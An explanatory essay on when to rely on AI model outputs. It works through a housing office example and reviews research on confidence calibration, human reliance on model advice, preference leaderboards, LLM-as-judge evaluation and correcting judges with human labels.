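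A record of versions doesn't reveal gradual changes in the letters or in the clerk's checking, so the office needs to keep testing. It could mark 50 randomly chosen letters each month and investigate if the model got eight or more wrong. If the model were still right 92% of the time, it would make that many errors by chance in about 4% of months. If its success rate had fallen to 85%, the office would have a 48% chance of noticing in any given month and about an 86% chance of noticing within three months.

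The value of this monitoring depends on how many letters the office handles. With 1,000 a month, a model that is right 92% of the time saves 200 minutes, while one that is right 85% of the time loses 500. Marking 50 letters at two minutes each takes 100 minutes, half the time the better model saves. A sample of 50 is about as likely to reveal a decline in an office with 10,000 letters a month, where marking it would take only a twentieth of the time saved.

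## Can a model's stated confidence show which answers to rely on?

A success rate of 90% doesn't show the clerk which letters the model will send to the wrong team. But a model can state its confidence in each answer, such as "80% sure". If its stated confidence tends to be low when it is wrong, she can check the low-confidence letters and let the rest through.

Suppose the office tests two models that each route 90 of 100 letters correctly. The first makes eight of its ten errors among its 20 least confident answers. If the clerk routes those 20 letters herself, only two errors remain among the other 80, so 97.5% of them are right. The second model makes only two of its errors among its 20 least confident answers. Removing those 20 leaves eight errors in 80, so its success rate is still 90%.

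Both models are exactly at the office's 90% threshold, so using either one unchecked saves no time on average. If the clerk takes the 20 letters on which the model's stated confidence is lowest, using the first model for the other 80 saves 78 minutes and loses 18, a net saving of 60 minutes. Using the second model the same way still saves no time.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Here, the AUC measures discrimination as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half.

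A model can be calibrated even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states 70% and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but the user can't tell which answers to check because they all have the same stated confidence.

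The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, testers sort the answers into bands by confidence and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

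Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. The table shows three sets of confidences that the first model might state for the same 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every letter | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| 97.5% for 80 letters, 60% for the other 20 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.83 |
| 99% for 80 letters, 95% for the other 20 | 8.2 points | 0.092 | 0.83 |

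ECE doesn't distinguish the first row from the second, although only the second helps the clerk. The Brier score does, because it rewards discrimination as well as calibration. In the third row, a clerk who accepts every answer above her 90% threshold will accept all 100. The office can correct this if its own test shows that answers marked "95%" are right only 60% of the time. No correction can help with the first row, because every answer has the same stated confidence.

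### How models score

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, measured the stated confidence of 15 models, three of which were GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. A quarter of the questions were about physical scenes, a quarter were precise calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word from a well-known text. The rest were "unknowable", such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered the whole set three times.

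Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A program that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, came last at 0.367. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

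ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration diverge, because its Brier score equalled the winner's to three decimal places. The one human volunteer, who had a minute per question and access to the internet, is a better example. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for Gemini, but had almost the same Brier score, 0.105. Anyone who states their own overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer gets a Brier score of a(1 − a), where a is that accuracy. This would be 0.208 for the volunteer and 0.143 for Gemini. The volunteer's actual score was about half the constant-confidence figure, while Gemini's was only 28% lower, so the volunteer's confidence said more about which answers were right.

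The questions were chosen to provoke particular failures, so these scores don't show how the models would do on ordinary work. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports results for twelve models on three kinds of task: short factual questions (SimpleQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and the AIME mathematics exam. The table gives accuracy for four of the models, with ECE in percentage points in brackets.

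| Model | SimpleQA | MedQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% (52.7) | 92.1% (2.6) | 66.7% (17.6) |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% (70.5) | 91.3% (3.5) | 11.7% (73.8) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% (58.5) | 91.0% (2.6) | 75.0% (7.2) |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% (84.1) | 80.8% (14.2) | 15.0% (84.7) |

Someone who had checked GPT-4o's stated confidence only on the medical questions in MedQA would have thought that confidence highly reliable, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was twenty times as high on SimpleQA. The low errors on MedQA may partly reflect how easy the exam was for these models, because a model that always states 90% confidence looks well calibrated on any test where it is right 90% of the time.

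How well confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones also varied. Wu and colleagues accepted each model's answers one at a time, from most to least confident, and averaged the error rates of the accepted answers across all steps. If confidence carries no information, this average equals the overall error rate. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the average was 76% and the overall error rate was 79%, so its confidence was nearly useless for choosing answers. Its confidence was more useful on MedQA, where the figures were 5% and 9%.

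#### The cost of confident mistakes

ECE also hides the harm a few very confident errors can do. Wu and colleagues therefore propose the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which measures what people would gain by accepting an answer whenever its stated confidence reaches their reliance threshold. Gains and losses at each threshold follow the exam scoring described earlier. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is s for a right answer with confidence s and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one.

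By this formula, a wrong answer scores −0.19 at a confidence of 50% and −3.6 at 99%. Someone who never uses the model scores zero. All twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so on average people would have done better to ignore them than to go by their stated confidence. Llama 3.3 and a medium-sized Mistral model had almost the same ECE there, 68.1 and 68.8 points, but Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers with near certainty.

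An office with a single known threshold can calculate its gains and losses at that threshold. It doesn't need this average, which weights users with thresholds of 50% and 99% equally.

#### Hard and easy questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked more closely at question difficulty. They published their plan before collecting data, then tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their average score was 58.6%, but most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

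Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

One of the six sets varied the difficulty while keeping the question the same. A model guessed the age at which a person of a given sex who had reached a given age would die, then stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Michael and colleagues calculated the true probability from United States life tables. The models' average stated probability was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%. The five models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six others, with an average ECE of 3.7 points compared with 15.0.

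The models date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers kept only the questions for which every model gave a usable response, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. If the discarded puzzles were harder than the ones they kept, the study understates how overconfident the models are on hard questions.

#### Ratings other than confidence

A model's rating of how much effort a task took can reveal mistakes better than its confidence does. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, then rate seven things from 1 to 10, including confidence, effort, their own ability and how pleasant the task was. Replacing confidence with each model's best single rating, usually effort or ability, raised the AUC for predicting mistakes by an average of 7 to 10 points, depending on task difficulty and model type.

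These gains are slightly overstated because the researchers chose the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. Effort ratings worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence ratings worked best on recall tasks. Averaging all seven ratings predicted mistakes less well than using confidence alone. Programs trained to combine the ratings did better, but a user can only train one with answers already marked right or wrong.

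### Checking confidence on the task

Because both calibration and discrimination change with the task, the office has to check them on its own letters. Ren and colleagues found that when models made predictions from tables, their confidence was least informative where a warning was most needed, and the same may be true of the office's letters. The check adds little work if the office is already running a test, since it only has to record the stated confidence next to each result and count the right answers in each confidence band.

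However, each confidence band needs enough letters to estimate its accuracy well. In the opening example, the first model was right on 78 of its 80 most confident answers, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 91% to 99%. It was right on 12 of the other 20, which gives a wider interval of 39% to 78%. If the office picks the cut-off that looks best on these letters, it should test that cut-off on new ones, as it would with a prompt.

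The office can also correct the model's stated confidences. Wu and colleagues did this with isotonic regression, which uses marked cases to replace each confidence with the success rate observed at about that level. The method never reverses the order of two answers. For five models on SimpleQA, ECE fell from 61–89 points to 6 or less, and BAS rose from well below zero to very close to zero.

Corrected confidence therefore stopped users from losing by relying on the models but left them almost no reason to use the models. GPT-4o-mini answered only about 9% of the questions correctly, and its corrected confidence was low for nearly every answer, so a user who required 50% confidence would accept almost none of them. Correction would help much more with the clerk's first model, which gives good answers that corrected confidence could identify. Wu and colleagues note that the benefit depends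 on how well the marked cases match the cases the model is used for.

How the office asks for confidence also matters. When the models listed three possible answers with a probability for each, BAS improved for all five models tested, rising from −2.97 to −0.25 for Llama 3.3. Accuracy and the ranking of answers by confidence hardly changed, so the new wording made the stated confidence more realistic without making mistakes easier to find.

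### What people make of a model's confidence

In an ordinary chat, the clerk sees an answer and an explanation, usually without a confidence score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in such answers with the probabilities the model calculates internally. The study's 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right.

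The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' normal explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers had picked questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly, which probably made the models' AUC higher than it would be on an ordinary mix of questions. The people also lacked expertise in most of the topics. When they overruled a model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions.

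Steyvers and colleagues showed other participants explanations that varied in length and in wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting wrong ones. The wording had a strong effect, so the researchers simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the judgements where the two agreed. In those judgements, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. No participant used such a model, and someone who did might learn to read its phrases differently over time.

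People also respond to simple confidence labels, even when the labels are misleading. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles, right advice had high confidence and wrong advice had low confidence, and accuracy rose by 20 percentage points (95% interval 18 to 23). On seven others, the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points (0 to 4).

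The study calls these labels "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but they are closer to perfect and reversed discrimination between right and wrong answers. It did not test an ordinary overconfident model, which states high confidence whether its answers are right or wrong. The 18-point difference therefore shows that people act on the labels, but it isn't an estimate of how much the office would gain by correcting a typical model's confidence.

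### Disclaimers, highlighting, explanations and sources

Many chatbots show a general warning instead of a confidence level for each answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared such a warning with two other measures in a preregistered experiment with 400 participants. Each person answered two law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice written by GPT-4o. About a quarter saw the plain advice, and another quarter also saw a reminder to verify it. The third group saw the advice with highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, and the fourth saw reasoning without the final answer.

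The main outcome was how often people followed helpful advice divided by how often they followed unhelpful advice. Only the disclaimer raised this ratio significantly, and only on the law school questions (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. If none of the three interventions worked on either task and the six comparisons were independent, at least one result that strong would still occur by chance about a fifth of the time. A disclaimer that is the same for every answer also can't show which answers are wrong, so any benefit must come from people reading more carefully.

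On the same questions, highlighting and hidden answers made people better at resisting wrong advice. People also seemed to follow right advice less often, though that drop was not significant. The clerk might well accept this trade-off because her threshold is high, but an office with a low threshold might not.

Explanations can increase reliance without making it more selective. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Explanations made people more likely to rely on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

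People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that occurred naturally in the models' text rather than assigning them at random, so other features of those explanations may have contributed. Sources are more practical for an office, because a person can check the answer against them. For a routed letter, the equivalent of a source might be the sentence that led to the choice of team.

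*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), a second study of explanations, used science and mathematics problems that participants probably could not solve. They were split into five groups of 25 and judged eight answers, half of them correct. The table shows how often each group accepted the answers. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates in the paper.

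| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning in full | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only arguments on both sides improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who saw both sides. The group that saw no explanation judged 53.8% correctly, but in groups this small the difference could easily be chance. They also report that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust, meaning the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Yet that share was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw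 no explanation. People who saw both sides were the least likely to accept wrong answers, so the approach is worth a larger trial.

### Should leaderboards report calibration?

Published calibration scores could at least show whether a model's confidence is worth testing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose including a calibration score with every benchmark result and adding a column for it to leaderboards. They checked the published reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did, and it showed that training on human feedback had made calibration worse.

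The proposal would be easy to adopt. Most benchmarks already mark each answer right or wrong, so testers would only need to add the model's confidence in each one. Adopting it might also change how developers train models, since they tend to improve what leaderboards measure. That expectation is reasonable, but the proposal is a position paper and includes no experiment to test it. It also does not settle how to handle open-ended work, where there is often no agreed right or wrong answer.

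Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's argument for calibration is partly an argument for discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. They compare two models that are each right 90% of the time and prefer the one whose errors are flagged. But a well-calibrated model may not flag any errors, as their own example of a constant 70% confidence shows. They still describe AUC, which measures discrimination, as less useful than calibration for deployment. A column containing only ECE would also be easy to game, because a developer could get close to zero by having the model state its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. They acknowledge this weakness and note that the Brier score doesn't share it.

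Testers would also have to agree on how to measure a model's confidence. Its internal probabilities, the figure it states and the doubt its wording conveys can all differ, and most users see only the wording. A model could show excellent calibration on a leaderboard that used internal probabilities, even if it worded every answer with equal certainty.

A column showing the success rate on the 80% of answers with the highest confidence might be more useful to someone deciding which answers to check. The clerk's two models would both score 90% on accuracy, but this column would show 97.5% for one and 90% for the other. It would still describe only the benchmark's questions, and GPT-4o's results on medical exams and factual questions show that performance on one set of questions can be a poor guide to the next task.

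## How can reliance be set when no single answer is correct?

Routing letters is easy to test because experienced clerks can agree on where nearly every letter should go. Suppose the housing office now wants the model to suggest what clerks should say in reply to difficult letters. One tenant writes that damp in her flat is making her son cough. She has not paid rent for three months and says she won't until the office deals with the damp.

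Good advice saves the clerk 20 minutes, and acting on bad advice wastes an hour of the office's time, so the reliance threshold is 60/80, or 75%. To check whether the model meets this threshold, the office has to count how often the advice is good, but the office has no answer key.

### Why the answer key is missing

An answer key can be missing for different reasons, and this letter involves three of them.

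A correct answer may exist but be too expensive to check. For example, a tenant may read in a model's answer that the damp in their flat comes from condensation and that they should air the flat. A surveyor could find out whether a leaking pipe is to blame, but a visit would cost far more than the 20 minutes saved by the advice are worth.

Several answers may be good by a standard that everyone shares. The clerks agree that a reply should get the facts right, deal with both the damp and the rent, and say what happens next, and dozens of different replies would do all that.

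People may also disagree about what makes a reply good, even when they agree on the facts. Two clerks read the same letter. One thinks a good reply presses for the arrears, because rent pays for other tenants' repairs. The other would leave the arrears out until the damp is gone.

Some apparent disagreements come from badly framed questions. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where an instruction gives too little context to show what the speaker wants, from vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined. If nobody has said whether a surveyor has already visited, clerks may recommend different replies because they imagine different cases. If the office asks them whether the advice is "appropriate", they may interpret the word differently. The office should supply the missing context and define its terms before collecting ratings. If the clerks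 still disagree, they may be disputing the definition itself.

Collecting more labels, meaning more people's verdicts on the same advice, can correct for individual mistakes, but it can't settle a disagreement in which no single answer is correct. Suppose each clerk has a 60% chance of correctly judging the cause of the damp, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of five clerks is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If 60% of clerks would press for the arrears, a majority of 101 will likewise favour pressing 98% of the time. But this shows only which view is more common, because the other 40% haven't made a mistake that more votes could correct.

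| Why there is no answer key | Example from the letter | What more labels can do |
|---|---|---|
| The truth is costly to check | What causes the damp | Find the truth, if the labels come from real checks or from people who make independent mistakes |
| Several answers are good | How to word the reply | Measure how often the advice is good, if raters can accept more than one answer |
| People dispute the standard | Whether to press for the arrears | Measure how opinion divides, without settling the dispute |

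Even on the cause of the damp, asking more clerks may not help. If every clerk has learned to blame condensation, all 101 will make the same mistake. The office would learn more by sending a surveyor to 30 flats.

### Comparing the model with experts

People can often say which of two answers is better even when they can't name a single right one. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used such comparisons in *GDPval* to test models on professional work. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned examples of their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

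For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The researchers ran each model three times per task and had three people grade each result. Each comparison took over an hour on average. In 47.6% of comparisons, experts judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the professional's.

Work that loses to an expert's may still be good enough to use, so that percentage is not a success rate. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost. In about 29% of ratings, the experts judged the model's work bad or catastrophic, and in about 23% they judged it better than the human's after all. In most of the rest, they found it acceptable but weaker. GPT-5 won outright on 39% of tasks, so it lost on at most 61%, and at most about 18% of its work both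 lost and was unfit for use. Roughly 3% of the losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis.

The experts often disagreed. The researchers scored each comparison as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's. They measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%. Two people tossing coins would average 50%, so the experts got only about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness rather than different standards. METR had a similar difficulty when software maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

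Comparisons like these have other weaknesses. Graders may have recognised some models by their style, and Grok's answers sometimes included its name. The requests also included nearly everything a worker needed to know. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble inferring the missing context. A clerk's request for advice is more likely to resemble the shortened requests.

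The work also takes a long time to check. Experts spent 109 minutes on average reviewing a piece of work that would take 404 minutes to produce. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how fast experts would work if they tried a model once, reviewed the result, and did the task themselves whenever the model's work was not better than a human's. With GPT-5, they would work 1.12 times as fast as without a model. With the older GPT-4o, they would work only 0.87 times as fast, because they would so often have to do the task themselves after the review.

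The housing office could run a small comparison with 50 old letters. An experienced clerk and the model would each write advice for every letter, and a second clerk would pick the better advice without knowing who wrote it. If the second clerk picks the model's advice about half the time, it is roughly as good as the first clerk's. The office should also check whether each piece of advice is good enough to use, because the better of two answers can still be bad.

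### Scoring against a list of criteria

A preference between two pieces of advice doesn't explain what was wrong with the loser. A rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, makes the standard explicit. The best-known example for language models is *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI built from 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, most of them specific to one conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets. The answer's score is

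score = points earned / highest possible number of points

Suppose a rubric for the damp letter gives five points for saying that the office must investigate the damp whether or not she pays her rent, three for giving an inspection date, and two for plain language. It deducts six for threatening eviction. Advice that accepts the duty to investigate and promises an inspection on Tuesday, but threatens eviction in legal jargon, earns 5 + 3 − 6 = 2 points out of 10, or 20%.

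A rubric suits tasks with several good answers, because replies with different wording can meet the same criteria. It also splits a vague question into narrower ones that are easier to agree on. Arora and colleagues report that, when judging whether answers met a set of criteria, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors roughly as well as the doctors agreed with one another.

An average score of 60% could mean that every reply earned 60% of its points, or that 60% of the replies were perfect and the rest earned no points, so it doesn't show how many replies are good enough to use. To compare a model with the reliance threshold, the office has to decide what makes a reply acceptable, for example at least eight points and no threat of eviction, and then count the replies that qualify.

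Assigning points also involves value judgements. A clerk who wants to press for the arrears would add a criterion that rewards a sentence doing so, while her colleague would deduct points for it. Once they agree on a rubric, a grader can apply it consistently, but this consistency doesn't show that they chose the right criteria.

People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they may not know those criteria until they start grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nine practitioners who used a tool that helped them write criteria and grade outputs. They changed their criteria as they read more outputs, and some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen. The paper calls this criteria drift.

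Nine people are too few to show how common this is, but it could plausibly happen in the office. A clerk might not think to penalise advice that apologises for the damp until she reads an apology that seems to admit legal liability. If she then marks the remaining letters more strictly, the early and late scores will measure different things. As with the prompt, she should revise the rubric on one set of letters, then score a fresh set without changing it further.

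### Counting the public's votes

Rubrics need someone to write down a standard, whereas preference leaderboards let members of the public vote by whatever standard they like. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the method behind LMArena. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two models and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which limits how much visitors' expectations of a model affect its ratings.

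The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a rating R such that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 20-point lead should win about 53%. Because the method needs only pairwise comparisons, it can rank models that have never been compared directly.

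Chiang and colleagues had experts judge samples of the same contests. The experts agreed with the public 72% to 83% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. The voters are therefore not choosing at random, and their votes are useful evidence about which answers people tend to like.

Preference votes are much weaker evidence of whether to rely on a reply than of which reply people prefer. A voter can't easily tell whether damp comes from condensation, so a confident wrong answer may win. A single rating also hides disagreement about what makes a reply good. If 60% of voters prefer replies that press for arrears and 40% prefer replies that leave them out, a model that always presses will be rated about 70 points higher than an otherwise identical model that never does. An office that agrees with the 40% should choose the lower-rated model.

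In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that the ranking was also unfair to some developers. They found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. They also found that large companies' models appeared in far more contests, which gave those companies more training data. In one experiment, training on such data raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

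LMArena replied that it had published its policy on private testing a year earlier and that any developer could use it. It disputed several of the figures and said a released model's public score comes from fresh votes. It also pointed out that Arena-Hard uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment did not show that human votes would produce the same gain.

The point about fresh votes addresses part of the criticism. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each private rating has a standard error of ten points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high by luck, and fresh votes remove that error. But if the versions really differ, choosing the winner also selects for whatever voters like, such as a friendly tone or a longer answer. Fresh votes will confirm that preference without showing that the answers are more useful to anyone else. A developer with 27 attempts can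 also exploit that preference better than one with a single attempt.

### Using a language model as the judge

Experts are slow, and the office can't ask the public to read its tenants' letters. An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs, is far cheaper. It can score a single output, choose between two, or rank a longer list. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of such judges in software engineering. It cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because it takes time, money and specialised knowledge.

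How closely a judge agrees with people depends on what it is judging. An early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences 85% of the time when ties were left out. Humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. On GDPval's harder professional tasks, an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. That five-point gap is about a quarter of the experts' agreement above chance.

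Language models used as judges can agree with each other and still disagree with people. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare models' work on GDPval tasks with the experts' work. As a check, it gave the same comparisons to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, and each pair of judges gave the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. The results therefore probably don't depend on a quirk of a single judge. But if all three judges rate long, well-formatted reports too highly, comparing their verdicts with each other won't reveal the error.

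Zheng and colleagues showed that model judges can favour an answer because it comes first or because it is longer. Testers can correct for order by showing the judge each pair both ways round. Judges may also prefer their own developer's models. GDPval's grader, itself an OpenAI model, agreed less well with experts on work by capable OpenAI models than on work by other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own writing. An office that uses a model to write advice should therefore choose a judge from a different developer.

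Some of a judge's errors vary from one run to the next. He, Shi and colleagues argue that judges stay consistent because they don't get tired, but scores can vary without fatigue. In an experiment described in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each answer ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the score the same judge gave most often. Many good and bad answers also received identical scores. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, likewise found that judges' ratings were inconsistent across a range of text-generation tasks. Averaging ten ratings reduces this noise, but it doesn't remove any bias that affects all ten.

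### Correcting the judge with human labels

The office doesn't have to choose between a cheap, biased judge and a few expensive human labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) sets out a way to combine them:

estimate = judge's average on many outputs + average of (human label − judge's label) on a labelled sample

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 2,000 pieces of advice. On another 100, chosen at random from the same source, the judge passes 78 and experienced clerks pass 70. The judge's pass rate is eight points too high, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 8 = 72%. The correction moves the model from above the office's 75% threshold to below it. At 72%, a hundred pieces of advice save 1,440 minutes and lose 1,680.

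The correction works even if the judge is biased, because the labelled sample shows the judge's average error, whatever its cause. But the judge, its instructions and the mix of letters must be the same in the labelled sample as in the rest. If the clerks label only short letters, they will measure the judge's average error on short letters instead of on the full mix.

The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the clerks disagree about individual letters. Suppose they disagree on 12 of the 100, with the judge passing ten that the clerks fail and failing two that they pass. The margin of error on the 72% is then about 6.8 points either way. With the 100 human labels alone, it would be nine points, and the office would need about 170 labels to match the combined method, so the saving is useful but modest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the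 Frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge's verdicts differed from the clerks' on 40 of the 100 letters, about as many as would differ by chance, the margin would grow to about 12 points. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving an uninformative judge less weight.

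#### When the human label is disputed

All of this treats the clerks' labels as correct. Suppose half the clerks want the advice to press for arrears and half don't. The first group passes 60 of the 100 labelled pieces, and the second passes 80. The estimate is then 80 + (60 − 78) = 62% using the first group's labels and 80 + (80 − 78) = 82% using the second's.

The office would lose 1,040 minutes per hundred letters by one standard and save 560 by the other. If it pools the two groups' labels, it gets a 72% success rate again, which matches neither group's own figure. Labelling 5,000 letters would shrink the margin of error around each figure but would not close the 20-point gap between them. The correction brings the judge's results into line with the labellers' standard, so the corrected result is at least as open to dispute as that standard.

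### When a rater can defend two ratings

Each clerk in that example had a firm opinion, but a single clerk may think that two ratings of the same advice are reasonable. This is called rating indeterminacy. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how it affects the choice of an LLM judge.

People usually choose the LLM judge whose ratings agree most often with human ratings. Most tests of this agreement use forced choice, where the rater must select a single rating. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater selects every rating that could reasonably apply.

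Forced choice, where each person must pick one answer, hides whether they would also accept another. Suppose the office asks 20 clerks whether a piece of advice is too harsh. In one case, ten are sure that it is and ten are sure that it isn't. In another, all 20 think either answer is defensible and pick one at random. Both cases can produce ten votes for "yes" and ten for "no". If the clerks instead give response sets, marking every answer they find acceptable, ten will include "yes" in the first case and all 20 will in the second.

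Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers cannot recover response sets (all the ratings each rater considers reasonable) from forced choices alone unless the question includes instructions for cases where more than one rating seems right. For example, the question can include a "maybe" option with instructions to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

#### How the usual method picks the wrong judge

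Suppose the office wants a judge that will hold back any advice a clerk could reasonably call too harsh. Of 100 pieces of advice, clerks consider 60 clearly fine and 20 clearly harsh, and they could defend either rating for the other 20. When forced to choose, they call those 20 fine.

Judge A rates every piece exactly as the clerks do, but when forced to choose one label, it labels the 20 borderline pieces harsh. Judge B rates the borderline pieces as clearly fine and also gets ten of the clear ones wrong.

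| | Agrees with clerks' forced choices | Makes the right decision about holding advice back |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80 | 100 |
| Judge B | 90 | 70 |

The usual test ranks Judge B higher because Judge B happens to resolve doubtful cases the way the clerks do, but Judge A is much better for the office's purpose.

#### The experiments

Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 rating tasks built from existing data, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They tested nine commercial language models as judges. For each measure of agreement with humans, they took the top-ranked judge and checked how well it did on two practical jobs, deciding which outputs to suppress and estimating how many outputs had some property. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

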